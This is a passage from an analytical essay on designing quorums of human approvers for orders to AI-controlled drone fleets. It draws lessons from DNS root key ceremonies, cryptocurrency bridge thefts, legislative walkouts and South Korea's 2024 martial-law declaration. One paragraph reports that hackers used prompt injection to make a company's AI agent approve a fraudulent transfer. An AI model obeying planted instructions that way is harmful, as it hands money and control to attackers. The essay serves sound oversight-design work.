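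Staff also signed enough material for nine months instead of three. IANA had changed its policy on 7 April, 16 days before the ceremony, to allow signing further ahead than usual. It kept the extra signatures and gave them to Verisign in stages. Pavez (2020) recorded the handover of the last set, for the first quarter of 2021, on 16 November. A ceremony in February 2021 covered another nine months. Several times over the two years, IANA avoided assembling a quorum.

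### The key change of October 2026

IANA also has to replace the guarded key occasionally. This takes much longer than a ceremony because computers worldwide must trust the new key before IANA stops using the old one. The first change was due in October 2017, but ICANN and Verisign postponed it for a year when confusing data suggested that some systems were not ready (Wessels and Arends, 2026, *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*). The pandemic then disrupted plans for a second change. In 2023 IANA generated a new key but abandoned it because the devices that protected it were nearing the end of their supported life.

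The replacement, generated in April 2024, appeared in the root zone in January 2025 and began signing on 11 October 2026. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* explains that a long standby period would also let IANA switch to the new key early in an emergency. By July 2026, more than 95 per cent of the systems that reported which keys they trusted had come to trust the new one.

ICANN announced on 15 October that the change had gone as planned and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found no major outages in the first days. One administrator reported that mail had stopped on servers running older software, and a router owner found that the device recognized only the old key.

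Changing the approvers for an AI-controlled fleet would raise the same problem if some machines missed the update. About 3.5 per cent of the systems that Wessels and Arends sampled still trusted the root's first key seven years after IANA revoked it. A drone that spent a year in storage might likewise accept orders from dismissed officials and reject orders from their successors. The drones could require a recent list of approvers before attacking, but an enemy could then ground them by blocking the list.

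### What an AI command quorum could borrow

An AI command quorum could use spare approvers and a second site with little change. The spares should live and work in different places, and the second site should have its own power, communications and signing equipment. Each approver could also sign a harmless message once a week to show that he still has his key. This would take little effort, reveal a lost key before a crisis, and make it harder for an approver who wanted to block an order to claim that he had just lost his key.

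A recovery quorum is useful for government AI but more dangerous than it is for the DNS root. Its members would replace lost keys, and if enough of them were corrupt, they could give the new keys to accomplices. A government could reduce this risk by setting a high threshold for replacing a key and activating each new key only after three days, so that existing approvers had time to object. Spare approvers would cover for the missing one in the meantime. But three days might be far too long if a bomb had killed most of the approvers.

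The root's largest advantage is that IANA knows months ahead what it must sign and when the old signatures will expire. It also had no enemy trying to stop the ceremonies of 2020. An order to repel an invasion has neither advantage. The root's record is therefore good evidence that a quorum can survive accidents, but weak evidence that it could survive an attack timed to exploit its delays.

Signing in advance works for the root because the signatures cover a list of keys that IANA has already checked. Someone who stole the extra signatures could not alter that list. Even so, IANA normally forbids signatures that expire more than 180 days ahead. One good reason for such a limit is that a thief who obtained one of Verisign's working keys could make use of any advance signature vouching for that key.

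When approvers sign an attack order in advance, they don't yet know the facts it depends on. Suppose five of seven approvers sign an order in January to bomb a neighbour's airfields if it invades, and a duty officer keeps the order in a safe. In March the two countries make peace. The officer can still start a war alone, and so can a thief who opens the safe, because the drones check the signatures but not whether the signers would still approve. The approvers could revoke the order, but the revocation would have to reach every drone before the order did.

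Locking the order so that several custodians must release it would restore the need for a quorum, but an enemy could then block the order by killing the custodians or jamming their communications. A short expiry date would limit the damage from theft. But if the order lapsed after a week, the approvers would have to renew it 52 times a year, and they might soon sign it without thinking.

Signing ahead is easier to justify for interceptors that protect a city, because a false alarm usually does little harm. Approvers could authorize their use for 90 days at a time and renew the authorization every 30 days. If an attack then prevented the approvers from meeting, the authorization would still last at least 60 more days.

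## Stolen and frozen keys in cryptocurrency wallets

Thieves constantly attack cryptocurrency quorums, leaving a record of attacks that the DNS root lacks. A multisignature wallet is software on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) that releases funds only when m of its n keys sign. Its rules are usually public, so attackers know how many keys they need, and the ledger shows how much they took. The security firm Blockaid counted 212 incidents and $1.1 billion of losses in the first half of 2026, according to CryptoPotato's *Crypto Hacks Drain $1.1B in First Half of 2026* (2026). Misuse of privileged keys accounted for about $790 million of that, though some of those keys probably needed no other signature. Unrobbed wallets rarely make the news, so the cases below show how quorums fail but not how often.

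Many of the largest thefts have been from bridges, which lock up money on one blockchain and issue matching tokens on another. When someone returns the tokens, a group of computers called validators confirms this and signs the release of the money. Like officials who must decide from a report whether to approve an attack, the validators act on events that happened elsewhere.

### Five keys and one break-in

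The company Sky Mavis built the Ronin blockchain for the online game Axie Infinity. In March 2022, Ronin's bridge had nine validators and required signatures from five of them to release money. Sky Mavis ran four, so it could not release money alone. But in November 2021, when a surge of users overloaded the network, the company had asked for help from the Axie DAO, a separate organization that ran another validator. The DAO let Sky Mavis sign transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission.

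Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022) traces the theft to one employee, whom the attackers deceived with a targeted message. They got into the company's systems through that employee and took over its four validators. They then used the old permission to get the DAO's signature. On 23 March they withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million of the dollar-linked token USDC in two transactions. Fortune (2022) put the loss at about $620 million. The FBI blamed the Lazarus Group, hackers who work for North Korea.

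Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals. It discovered the theft six days later, only after a user complained that he could not withdraw 5,000 ether.

Sky Mavis had chosen a threshold of five because some validators had fallen behind the rest of the network, according to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022). A higher threshold would have let a few slow machines hold up everyone's withdrawals. After the theft, the company raised the threshold to eight of nine and kept the bridge closed for three months. It also increased the number of validators to 11, with a target of 21 and a long-term goal of more than 100.

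Ronin's nominal threshold was five signatures, but breaking into Sky Mavis gave the attackers all five. Its effective threshold, the smallest number of independent failures that can produce enough signatures, was therefore one. The effective threshold for blocking is the smallest number of independent failures that leaves too few signers.

Raising the threshold to eight made theft harder but also made the bridge easier to freeze. Suppose the DAO's permission was gone and five separate organizations ran the other five validators. A thief who broke into Sky Mavis would have four keys and would need to steal one from each of four more organizations, which raises the effective threshold from one organization to five. But any two validators can now block a withdrawal by refusing to sign, so a power cut at Sky Mavis would be enough to stop the bridge. Before the change, another organization would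 also have had to fail.

The way the keys were distributed seems a better explanation than the small number of validators, which Sky Mavis called the root cause. Ninety validators with a threshold of 50 would have been no safer if Sky Mavis had run 40 of them and been able to sign for ten others.

Harmony, another blockchain company, lost about $100 million from its Horizon bridge three months later. Two stolen keys were enough, although sources differ on the total: the security firm Halborn describes a two-of-five rule, while Fortune reported that two of four wallets had to approve. An outside expert had warned in April that the theft of two keys would lead to "another 9 figure hack", according to The Record's *FBI investigating $100 million theft from blockchain company Harmony* (2022).

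Harmony's founder, Stephen Tse, said that the company encrypted each key twice and that no single machine could read more than one of them, as quoted in Crypto News Australia's *Harmony Protocol's Multi-Sig Wallet Compromised in $100 Million Heist*. But Harmony stored the keys itself, so an intruder could move from one machine to the next within the company.

Harmony then raised its threshold to four of five. If the company still kept all five keys, a thief who had learned to steal two would have to steal two more in the same way. That is some improvement, but much less than adding two independent organizations would bring. Losing any two keys would now freeze the bridge, whereas under the two-of-five rule it would have taken four.

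### How to count independent failures

The same count applies to a government. Suppose that five of seven approvers must sign an order. Three work in the defence ministry, two in the president's office, one in a court and one in parliament, and each institution's technicians look after its approvers' keys. An attacker who breaks into the ministry and the president's office has five keys, so the effective threshold is two institutions. Disabling the ministry's three keys leaves only four, so a failure at that one institution blocks every order.

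More generally, if no organization controls more than c keys, an attacker must break into at least

m/c

organizations to forge an order, and disable at least

(n − m + 1)/c

to block one, with both results rounded up. With a threshold of five out of seven, these minimums are five and three if every approver belongs to a separate organization, three and two if c is two, and two and one if c is three.

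Finding c is the hard part. An organization chart for Ronin would have shown Sky Mavis with four keys, when it effectively controlled five. In a government, an auditor would have to look for the assistant who keeps a minister's card, the contractor who can reset it, and permissions granted during an earlier crisis. The auditor would then repeat the count for devices and software, much as Malkhi and Reiter listed groups of servers that might fail together, and use the smallest result.

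### A wallet that nobody could open

Shared software caused the opposite failure at Parity, which made a popular wallet for the Ethereum blockchain. Each group of owners chose its own threshold, but the wallets relied on one library of code to check signatures and send money. Qureshi explains that sharing the library saved money because Ethereum charges users to publish code.

Thieves exploited a flaw in Parity's wallets in July 2017, and Parity released a new library the next day. According to Condon's *Postmortem*, the new library also had a flaw, which let anybody become its owner. On 6 November a user did so and ran a command that deleted the library. He reported the problem himself in a GitHub post titled *anyone can kill your contract*. He added, "I accidentally killed it," according to Finance Magnates.

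The deletion froze about 513,774 ether, then worth some $154 million, in 587 wallets. The user gained no money from it. The owners still had all their keys and could sign as before, but the wallets no longer had any code to act on their signatures. A wallet that required one signature out of three therefore froze as completely as one that required all three.

Three months earlier, a user had recommended that Parity claim ownership of the library itself, which would have prevented the accident. Parity had evidently not considered that someone might delete it. The company had released the library to stop thefts, but the release also allowed a stranger to block every withdrawal.

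In December Parity proposed changing Ethereum so that someone could place new code at the address of a deleted program. Hacking Distributed (2017) urged caution about the security implications. Whoever supplies the replacement code could also change the rules for spending the money. Ethereum's users never agreed on a rescue, and the money stayed frozen.

If all the drones in a fleet check signatures with the same program, one faulty update could leave every drone unable to recognize any order, including an order to halt. Engineers could update a tenth of the fleet at a time and test each group before updating the next. This would limit the damage from a bad update, but it would also delay urgent repairs, leaving some drones with a known flaw in the meantime.

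### Eleven genuine signatures on a bad payment

The Liquid Network lost most of its bitcoin reserve in 2026, although no signing key was stolen or missing. Exchanges use the network to trade tokens that represent bitcoin held in this shared reserve. Fifteen members keep signing keys in dedicated hardware, and 11 must sign to release bitcoin. On 6 September they released about 4,000 bitcoin, worth $320 million, in exchange for tokens that should never have existed. This was about 95 per cent of the reserve, according to The Straits Times' *Bitcoin network says $405 million stolen in latest crypto hack* (2026).

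Protos' *How 4,000 BTC walked out of Blockstream's Liquid Network* reports that the withdrawal carried exactly 11 valid signatures. Preliminary analyses described in CVJ.CH's *Liquid Network-Hack* (2026) attributed the withdrawal to a bug in the network's shared software, which let the attackers create tokens not backed by bitcoin. The signers' systems checked that the payment was going to an authorized address but did not recheck the backing, and they paid out about twenty minutes after the request. A developer had written a fix on 3 August, but the version in use did not include it. The attackers claimed to be well-meaning hackers and offered to return most of the money once the bug was fixed.

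The independent monitoring service mempool.space rejected the block of transactions that contained the request, but software from Blockstream, the company that founded Liquid, accepted it. If five of the 15 signers had used software that rejected the block, only ten would have signed and the payment would have failed.

Using different software can also lead signers to reject good requests. In January mempool.space's figures for the reserve had briefly fallen well below the number of tokens in circulation, and Blockstream's co-founder, Adam Back, blamed out-of-date software at mempool.space. If he was right, signers who relied on that software might have blocked legitimate payments.

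When m of n signers must approve a request, a designer can calculate how many versions of the software they need. A bug that approves bad requests cannot authorize one by itself if it affects at most m − 1 signers. A bug that rejects good requests cannot block one by itself if it affects at most n − m. With 15 signers and a threshold of 11, these limits are ten and four. Running one version on ten signers and another on the other five would meet the first limit but not the second. Meeting both requires at least four versions, each on no more than four signers.

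In a five-of-seven command quorum, four stolen keys are too few to issue an order, and the government can still issue one if two keys are frozen. To keep a flaw in one kind of signing device within the first limit, a government would need two kinds of device, and to keep it within both limits it would need four. Four kinds would be expensive, and separate teams of engineers might still make the same mistake. If a government could afford only two, it should also keep a tested way to replace the faulty kind quickly.

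Using different devices helps less when signers rely on what a screen shows them. In the theft from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, genuine signers approved a transaction that malicious code had disguised as a legitimate one. Requiring more signatures does not prevent this if every signer sees the same false display. AI approvers can be deceived too. CryptoPotato reports that in May 2026 hackers tricked an AI agent belonging to the company Bankr into approving a transfer of about $216,000 through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that an AI model reads. Five copies of that agent might well have all approved the transfer.

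### When thieves bypass the signers

Some networks use threshold signatures, so that no validator ever holds the whole key. This protection depends on the signing procedure. On 15 May 2026, a vault on THORChain, a network for exchanging cryptocurrencies, lost about $10 million because flaws in the procedure leaked other validators' key shares to one participant, according to THORChain (2026).

THORChain normally requires about two-thirds of a vault's validators to sign, or 12 out of 18. But anyone who collects 12 shares of the key can rebuild it and sign without the other validators. The attackers did this by combining three small weaknesses, which took considerable skill, but they did not have to rob 12 organizations. Vaults on blockchains with a different signature scheme were never exposed.

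Chainflip, a similar exchange, had a much higher threshold, requiring signatures from 100 of 150 validators. On 21 November 2026 an attacker used a valid signature to take about $4.86 million from its Ethereum vault, according to The Block's *Chainflip's FLIP drops 34% after attacker drains $4.86 million from vault* (2026). Chainflip has not explained how. The data firm Bitquery found that the transaction had a 39-digit serial number when the next number due was around 315,000. Its signature was the only one of 299,677 since 2023 to break the sequence. This suggests that the attacker produced the signature outside the normal system, probably without the approval of 100 validators.

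The vault accepted the strange number because its rules required only that nobody had used the number before. Requiring the next number in sequence would probably not have stopped a thief who could sign anything, since he could have looked it up. But an unexpected number is still a useful warning. A drone that received a validly signed order with an unexpected serial number could, if it had time, wait and ask its approvers to confirm the order.

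Ordinary signatures also make a theft easier to investigate. Ronin's staff could match the signatures on the false withdrawals to five validators and so learn which keys the thieves had used, which a combined signature might have hidden.

### Changing the threshold by accident

A quorum protects funds only to the extent that the software enforces it. In August 2024 Ronin's operators upgraded the bridge through their normal approval process, and the upgrade made the bridge misread how many votes a withdrawal needed. Friendly hackers noticed and took about 4,000 ether and 2 million USDC, according to The Block's *Ronin bridge pauses amid $11.8 million outflow to MEV bot white hats* (2024). The people who approved the upgrade presumably did not know that it weakened the rule.

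Someone may also lower the threshold deliberately. KelpDAO, a cryptocurrency project, used outside verifiers to confirm messages between blockchains. The Defiant's *LayerZero's Incident Report Says Kelp Downgraded From 2-of-2 to 1-of-1 DVN* reports that KelpDAO had required two verifiers to agree but later relied on one, which the company LayerZero operated. KelpDAO says that LayerZero approved the change. LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026) describes how an attacker deceived one of the company's developers on 6 March 2026 and tampered with the servers that supplied LayerZero's information about the blockchains. On 18 April the attacker took about $292 million.

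A second verifier with its own sources of information might have refused to confirm the false message. LayerZero has since made three-of-three the default, so one verifier's breakdown will stop transfers. For government AI, an inspector could test the rule by sending a harmless order with one signature too few and checking that the system rejects it. The inspector should repeat the test after every software update.

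Ronin's loss in 2024 was small because the bridge limited the size of each withdrawal. The hackers took the maximum of each currency, about $12 million in all, from a bridge that still held more than $850 million. Ronin paused the bridge about 40 minutes after the first withdrawal. That limit alone would not have stopped a thief for long, since about 70 more withdrawals of that size would have emptied the bridge. A daily limit would have protected most of the money even if nobody had noticed the theft.

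Limits like this matter because people are often too slow to stop a theft. The attack on Chainflip took less than ten minutes, and another on the exchange Drift took 12 minutes and cost $285 million. A drone fleet could similarly be programmed to send no more than 20 armed drones a day into its own country's capital, however many valid signatures an order carried. A plotter with every key could then do only limited harm before others reacted, as long as those keys could not raise the limit. The rule would be much harder to justify for a fleet facing an invasion, because the enemy would know how many drones to expect.

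### Differences between a vault and a command system

Thieves want money, so they usually try to forge approvals and have little reason to block them. The record therefore tests safety severely but liveness only weakly. Parity's freeze, the largest blocking failure among these cases, was apparently an accident. A foreign enemy might gain far more from freezing a country's weapons than from stealing control of them, and would look for flaws that thieves ignore. In its audit of Chainflip, the security firm Trail of Bits rated the finding that "A malicious minority can ruin liveness" as only medium severity. The same flaw would be among the most serious in a system that had to shoot down missiles.

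A government has more at stake than the owners of a frozen wallet, who may lose their savings but not a war. Sky Mavis was able to close its bridge for three months and reimburse its users with the help of a $150 million investment. A defence ministry cannot suspend its air defences for three months after a break-in or compensate people for a city that its drones have seized. It has to choose a threshold that will still work while it repairs the damage.

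Thieves also tend to use stolen keys quickly, before the owners replace them or move the money. Someone planning a coup could keep stolen keys for years and use them all in one night, so the absence of forged orders is weak evidence that a government's keys are safe. Chainflip replaced its key every three days, which limits how long a stolen key is useful, although the theft came two and a half days after the last replacement. Approvers could also replace their keys on a schedule, but each change would have to reach every drone, including those in storage.

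Most of the approvers on these networks are computers that sign any request that passes their software's checks. Unlike the signers' systems at Liquid, an official could notice that an order makes no sense even when its paperwork is correct. The signers at Bybit were people, but they approved the theft because they relied on what the software showed them. A human approver is most useful when he can check the facts another way, for example by telephoning the commander whose base is supposedly under attack.

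## Boycotts that deny a quorum

Politicians who expect to lose a vote often have reason to block a quorum, while thieves have little. Most legislatures cannot act unless a minimum number of members attend, so a group too small to win a vote may still be large enough to prevent one by staying away.

### The Texas walkout of August 2025

The Texas House of Representatives has 150 members, and the state constitution requires two-thirds of them, or 100, to be present before it can do business. This means 51 absentees can stop it. Most US states require only a simple majority, according to KSAT's *Texas Supreme Court rejects Abbott’s request to remove Democratic Rep. Gene Wu* (2026), but the founders of Texas deliberately chose a higher threshold.

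In the summer of 2025, Republicans held 88 seats in the Texas House and Democrats held 62. At President Trump's urging, the Republicans planned to redraw the state's congressional districts to win up to five more seats in the U.S. House. The Democrats could not outvote them, so on 3 August more than 50 left the state.

The next day the remaining members voted 85 to 6 to have the absentees arrested, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas House issues arrest warrants for Democrats who left state* (2025). They could do this without a quorum because the constitution lets a smaller number "compel the attendance of absent members". But the warrants had no force outside Texas. House rules also allowed fines of $500 a day. Governor Greg Abbott and the attorney general asked the state's supreme court to remove some of the absentees from office, and a US senator brought in the FBI to help locate them.

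The Democrats came back by choice after two weeks. *Texas Democrats return to state, clearing way for new congressional maps* (Oppenheim, 2025) reports that 120 members answered the roll call on 18 August. They included 32 Democrats, when 12 would have been enough for a quorum. The House passed the map by 88 votes to 52 on 20 August, and Abbott signed it on 29 August.

The walkout failed to stop the map mainly because the Republicans had time to wait. The governor called a new session with almost the same agenda, and nobody needed the new districts until the following year's elections. Meanwhile, the absentees were away from home and owed more money each day.

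The Texas Democrats who walked out also lost influence over other bills. The Texas Tribune's *For their walkout, Texas Democrats get national attention* (2025) reports that the walkout united a divided Republican party, which then hurried through measures on abortion pills and transgender people's use of bathrooms that had stalled earlier in the year. "Now we're not even going to negotiate," said the chair of the Republican caucus. The Democrats replied that they had gained time to prepare a lawsuit and had prompted California to redraw five seats in their party's favour.

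A House committee did not set the penalties until April 2026, when it billed most absentees $8,354, more than their annual salary of $7,200 (The Texas Tribune, 2026). In May the supreme court refused to remove any of the absentees from office. Blacklock (2026), in *In Re State of Texas*, wrote for the court that the House's own powers had been enough to restore the quorum. Sullivan, in *In re Greg Abbott*, agreed with the result because two weeks had been too short to establish the facts, but wanted the court to be ready to remove absentees next time.

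### Oregon's ban on re-election

Oregon's voters had already approved a harsher penalty in 2022. Measure 113 bars any state legislator with ten or more unexcused absences in a session from serving the next term. Republican senators still walked out in 2023, for a record six weeks, to stall bills on abortion and other subjects. In February 2024 the state's supreme court upheld the disqualification of ten of them, according to JURIST's *Oregon Supreme Court bars ten state senators from reelection after walkout* (2024).

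The measure's wording may have weakened its deterrent effect. It disqualifies a member "for the term following the election after the member's current term is completed". Elections normally take place before a term ends, so some senators argued that the ban applied to the term after next. The Oregon Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Knopp v. Griffin-Valade*, but only after the walkout. Four of the ten senators who walked out would not face the ban until the 2026 election, according to KTVZ's *Oregon Supreme Court rules 10 GOP state senators who staged long walkout*.

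The ban also gives senators a strong reason not to start a long boycott, but no reason to end one once they have passed the limit. The tenth absence bars them from the next term, and later absences add no penalty. A daily fine keeps giving them a reason to return, since each further day adds the same amount.

### Empty seats at the WTO

A boycotter can also prevent a quorum by keeping seats empty. The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) has seven seats and needs three members to hear an appeal in a trade dispute. The WTO fills the seats by consensus, so any one country can block an appointment. The United States has done so since 2017, citing judicial overreach, according to RFD News' *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement*. As terms ended, the body fell below three members in December 2019, and all seven seats are now vacant. Kanth (2026) reported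 in *Trade* that on 23 June 2026 the United States blocked, for the 98th time, a request from 130 WTO members to fill them.

The United States was able to deny a three-of-seven quorum by waiting for members to retire. Such a quorum looks hard to block because five members must be missing, but the United States did not have to persuade any of them to stay away.

The WTO had guarded against obstruction elsewhere. A panel's report, the first ruling in a dispute, takes effect unless every country agrees to reject it, so the loser cannot block it alone. But the loser can appeal first, and with nobody to hear the appeal, the dispute stays unresolved. Lester calls this appealing "into the void" in *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis*. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the United States appealed a ruling against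 its tax credits to the body it was keeping empty.

A panel that approved orders to government AI could fail in the same way. Suppose it has five members, needs three signatures, and depends on the legislature to confirm new members. A hostile legislative majority could block every order, without ever voting on one, by refusing to confirm replacements until only two members were left. Letting approvers stay in office until their successors arrive would solve that problem, but a president who liked the current approvers could then keep them indefinitely by nominating nobody.

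### The absent Soviet delegate

In January 1950 the Soviet Union began boycotting the UN Security Council because the Nationalist government, which had lost mainland China to the Communists, still held China's seat. The UN Charter required the "concurring votes" of the five permanent members for any substantive decision. As a permanent member, the Soviet Union could have attended and vetoed any such decision.

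North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, and on 27 June the Council recommended that UN members help repel the attack. The UN Security Council's *Security Council resolution 83 (1950)* (1950) records seven votes in favour and one against, from Yugoslavia. Egypt and India did not vote, and the Soviet delegate was absent. According to *Soviet boycott of the United Nations*, the Soviet Union called the resolution illegal, arguing that all the permanent members had to be present. The Council acted on it anyway, and came to treat a permanent member's absence as an abstention, which does not block a decision.

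Absence could still defeat a Council resolution by leaving it short of votes, but it could not serve as a veto. A resolution needed seven votes out of 11, and this one had exactly seven, so it would have failed if any of its supporters had stayed away.

This is a sensible answer to a boycott, since the Soviet delegate could have walked in and voted no. It would be much less fair to a delegate whom an enemy had kidnapped. A panel that approves military orders has to expect both voluntary and forced absences, and may be unable to tell them apart in time.

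### What silence should count as

Suppose a five-member panel approves orders to an AI-controlled drone fleet, and three votes decide when everyone answers. The designer has three ways to treat an approver who says nothing:

- As a refusal. An order needs three signatures, however many approvers are silent.
- As an abstention. An order passes if more approvers sign than object.
- As consent after a deadline. An order passes after an hour unless three approvers object.

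The table compares them, assuming that every honest approver who can answer opposes a bad order and supports a good one.

| Silence counts as | Corrupt approvers needed to pass a bad order if all answer | The same if three honest approvers are silent | Silent approvers needed to stop a good order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 3 | Cannot pass | 3 |
| Abstention | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Consent | 3 | 0 | Silence cannot stop it |

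When a fleet's orders need approval from three of five people, the rules for counting silence are equally safe if everyone answers. They differ only when someone is silent, so an attacker's best move is often to silence approvers. If silence counts as refusal, a foreign enemy can ground the fleet by jamming three approvers. If it counts as consent, a plotter who can submit an order and jam the same three needs no corrupt approver, because only two people are left to object. Counting silence as abstention is a compromise, but a poor one by itself, because a single corrupt approver can send the fleet anywhere if the four honest ones are unreachable.

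A minimum number of signatures would improve the abstention rule. If an order needs a majority of the answers and at least two signatures, one corrupt approver can never pass it alone, and good orders still pass when three people are silent. However, if two pairs of approvers lose contact with each other, each pair could pass an order that contradicts the other's. Like a lowered fallback threshold, the rule therefore suits only orders that do little harm when they conflict.

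Legislatures often mix these rules. In Texas, an absent member doesn't count as a no when the House votes on a bill, but the House needs 100 members present to hold the vote, so the Democrats could do more by leaving than by voting no. A drone panel could have the same problem if it required at least three approvers to answer and followed the majority of those who answered. With two in favour, one against and two unreachable, an order would pass. If the opponent pretended that his radio had failed, only two would have answered and the order would lapse.

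If an order needs only a set number of signatures, an approver who objects gains nothing by pretending to be absent, because silence and refusal have the same effect. He might as well say that he objects, and his colleagues then learn that he is alive and why he disagrees. The panel should therefore have no separate attendance requirement.

### The value and cost of a minority veto

Defenders of walkouts say they protect people whom the majority could otherwise ignore. Gene Wu, who led the Texas House Democrats, told the court that he was representing his constituents more fully by staying away. Either party can use the tactic when it is in the minority. After the November 2026 election, Democrats were on course for an 83–67 majority in the Texas House, according to HPPR's *Democrats flip Texas House amid generational wave* (2026). Republicans would have 16 more members than they need to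 break a quorum.

The veto is also supposed to force the majority to bargain, but in Texas it did the opposite. A blocking minority has leverage only if delay hurts the majority more than the minority, and a redistricting bill can wait. The same veto is far more powerful over an urgent air-defence order, when using it does the most harm. Three officials who refused to approve interceptors during a missile attack could extract almost anything from a government.

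Abbott objected that a "small fraction" of members could stall every session until it ended. Fifty-one members are just over a third of the House, which is hardly a small fraction, but his worry about members holding legislation hostage has some force. The absent Democrats objected to one bill, but without a quorum the House could not pass any, including, as Texas Metro News pointed out, bills responding to deadly floods in the Hill Country.

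Approvers who sign each order separately can refuse one and pass the rest, so a dispute over one order blocks fewer of the others. They can still deliberately withhold approval to win an unrelated concession, and this danger is greatest for permissions that expire. If approvers must renew the authority to intercept missiles every 30 days, three of the five can threaten to let it lapse unless the president drops an unrelated policy. It would be safer to let purely defensive authority continue until three approvers vote to end it, and to count silence as refusal for attacks and for any use of force at home. The veto would then protect people against orders that can usually wait, but a faulty defensive system would run a little longer.

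### Remedies for absence

Compelling attendance works in a legislature because a member who is present can be outvoted. The Press Democrat's *Texas Supreme Court rules quorum-breaking Democrats can be arrested* reports that in 2021, during an earlier walkout, the court ruled that the House could have absentees brought back, and that Republicans then needed only four more people for a quorum. In a command quorum, the police can bring an approver to the room, but he can still refuse to sign. If they force him to sign, his signature no longer protects anyone. A plotter could also use the power to seize approvers to detain those he expected to object, much as troops can stop a legislature from voting.

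Penalties have a similar limit. A fine for failing to answer within an hour might make approvers easier to reach, but a determined blocker would answer no. A fine for answering no would push honest approvers to sign bad orders. Someone must also decide which absences are innocent. The Texas committee cancelled the fine of a member who was having fertility treatment and reduced that of another who had spent half the walkout with a sick relative in Pakistan. Those decisions sound reasonable, but the committee had a Republican majority and approved the final penalties on a party-line vote. An approver who expected his opponents to judge his excuses might hesitate to oppose them.

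The party in power can also rewrite the penalties. After the walkout, the Texas House raised its fines and began to take away absentees' seniority, but The Texas Tribune (2025) notes that the House adopts its rules anew every two years. A government that wants penalties for absent approvers to last should put them in a statute that the approvers' opponents cannot amend alone.

Alternates are a better remedy for accidents. Suppose each of the five approvers has an independent 10 per cent chance of being unreachable. The chance that at least three are unreachable, enough to block an order, is about 0.86 per cent. If each has one equally reliable alternate, it falls to about 0.001 per cent. But alternates do nothing against a boycott if the boycotters choose them, and if the president chooses them, he gains a vote whenever an approver is missing. The body that appointed an approver should therefore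 appoint his alternate too. The alternate should be able to act when the approver is silent, but not when he has refused.

The law should also say whether alternates count towards the quorum. In December 2026 a US appeals court held, in a case about proxy voting and a spending law for 2023, that the House of Representatives had violated the Constitution by counting absent members towards a quorum (Davidson 2026, *5th Circ*). A similar ruling years after an attack could not undo it.

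Another option is to lower the threshold after giving notice. For example, four of five approvers might normally have to sign, but three would be enough if a fourth had not answered within a day. Jamming two approvers' communications would then delay an order instead of blocking it. To preserve the veto, the lower threshold should apply only when approvers are silent, so that two explicit refusals still block the order. The notice must also reach the approvers, and a boycotter may refuse to acknowledge it, so the government would have to send it by several routes or announce it in public. A public announcement is easy for a vote on redistricting but impossible for a secret attack.

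If an approver receives the order, understands it and refuses to approve it, none of these remedies will work, and the only option is to replace him. A president who can replace approvers unilaterally can get around any threshold, so replacing an approver should be at least as hard as getting the order approved. The Texas constitution comes close to this rule, because expelling a member takes two-thirds of the House, the same share as a quorum.

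## Emergency powers in South Korea in December 2024

A president who cannot replace the approvers may still be able to bypass them by declaring an emergency. An emergency override is a procedure that skips approvals or delays in a declared emergency (engineers call it "break-glass", after fire alarms). Most command systems need one, because rules that work in peacetime may be too slow during an invasion. But if the person who declares the emergency also gains power from it, the override is the easiest way around the quorum. President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea tried this on the night of 3 December 2024, when he declared martial law and sent soldiers into the parliament.

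Martial law lets a South Korean president restrict speech and assembly and relax the need for arrest warrants. The State Council (the cabinet) must deliberate before he declares it, and the prime minister and the ministers concerned must countersign. He must then notify the National Assembly at once. A majority of all Assembly members (151 of 300) can require him to lift martial law.

### The State Council meeting

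The State Council needs 11 members for a quorum. It had exactly 11 that night, including Yoon and Prime Minister Han Duck-soo, according to The Asia Business Daily's *MoIS*. Han had suggested calling the ministers together. The Japan Times (2024) reported that several arrived with little idea why, and that the agriculture minister found out by asking the person next to her.

The Financial News' *He nodded as Yoon went to declare martial law* (2026) reports a trial court's reconstruction of what happened next, based on security camera footage from the presidential office. At about 10:04 p.m. the finance and foreign ministers were trying to talk Yoon out of declaring martial law while Han sat silent. The meeting began at 10:16 and ended at 10:18. Yoon then left to address the nation and declared martial law at 10:27.

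Han later told the Assembly that every minister present had expressed opposition or concern. Nobody can check this against the minutes, because the records sent to the interior ministry did not include what anyone said. Some ministers admitted to their staff that they had been afraid. One had wondered, "What if the military seizes my home?", according to The Korea Times (2025).

The quorum of 11 only required cabinet members to attend. All ten of Yoon's colleagues could have objected and still counted toward it, so in effect only Yoon had to approve martial law. The countersignature requirement did call for other people's approval, but Yoon declared martial law before anyone had signed.

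If one minister had stayed away, there would have been no quorum, though this probably would not have stopped Yoon. In November 2026 a majority of the Supreme Court described the meeting as little more than a formality that could not have constrained him, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Top court partially reverses ruling in former prime minister's martial law case*. But the court also noted that he acted as soon as he had a quorum, which suggests that he cared about appearing to have one and that a minister's absence might have delayed him.

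### The vote in the National Assembly

The Council on Foreign Relations points out that Yoon's timing ensured the Assembly would be empty. The opposition leader, Lee Jae Myung, livestreamed his journey there, urged citizens to come and protect it, and climbed a fence to get in. At 11:28 p.m. the military announced a ban on political activity. Police were closing the gates, and helicopters carrying special forces began landing behind the building at about 11:40, according to Reuters' *South Korea's short-lived martial law*.

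By around midnight more than 150 lawmakers had reached parliament, though many struggled to get inside (ABC News' *6 hours of anger, bravery and defiance*). Soldiers broke windows to enter the main building, and staff sprayed them with fire extinguishers. Yoon told the army's special warfare command to break down the door and pull out the people inside, because parliament did not yet have enough members for a vote. At about 1 a.m., with enough members present, all 190 voted to lift martial law.

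The 190 votes were 39 more than needed, so the soldiers would have had to remove 40 members to stop the vote from passing. The defence minister had also ordered the military's counterintelligence command to locate the Speaker and 14 party leaders for possible arrest. Arresting all 15 might have caused confusion, but at least 175 members would still have been able to vote. A five-of-seven command quorum has no such margin, because arresting three approvers is enough to block it.

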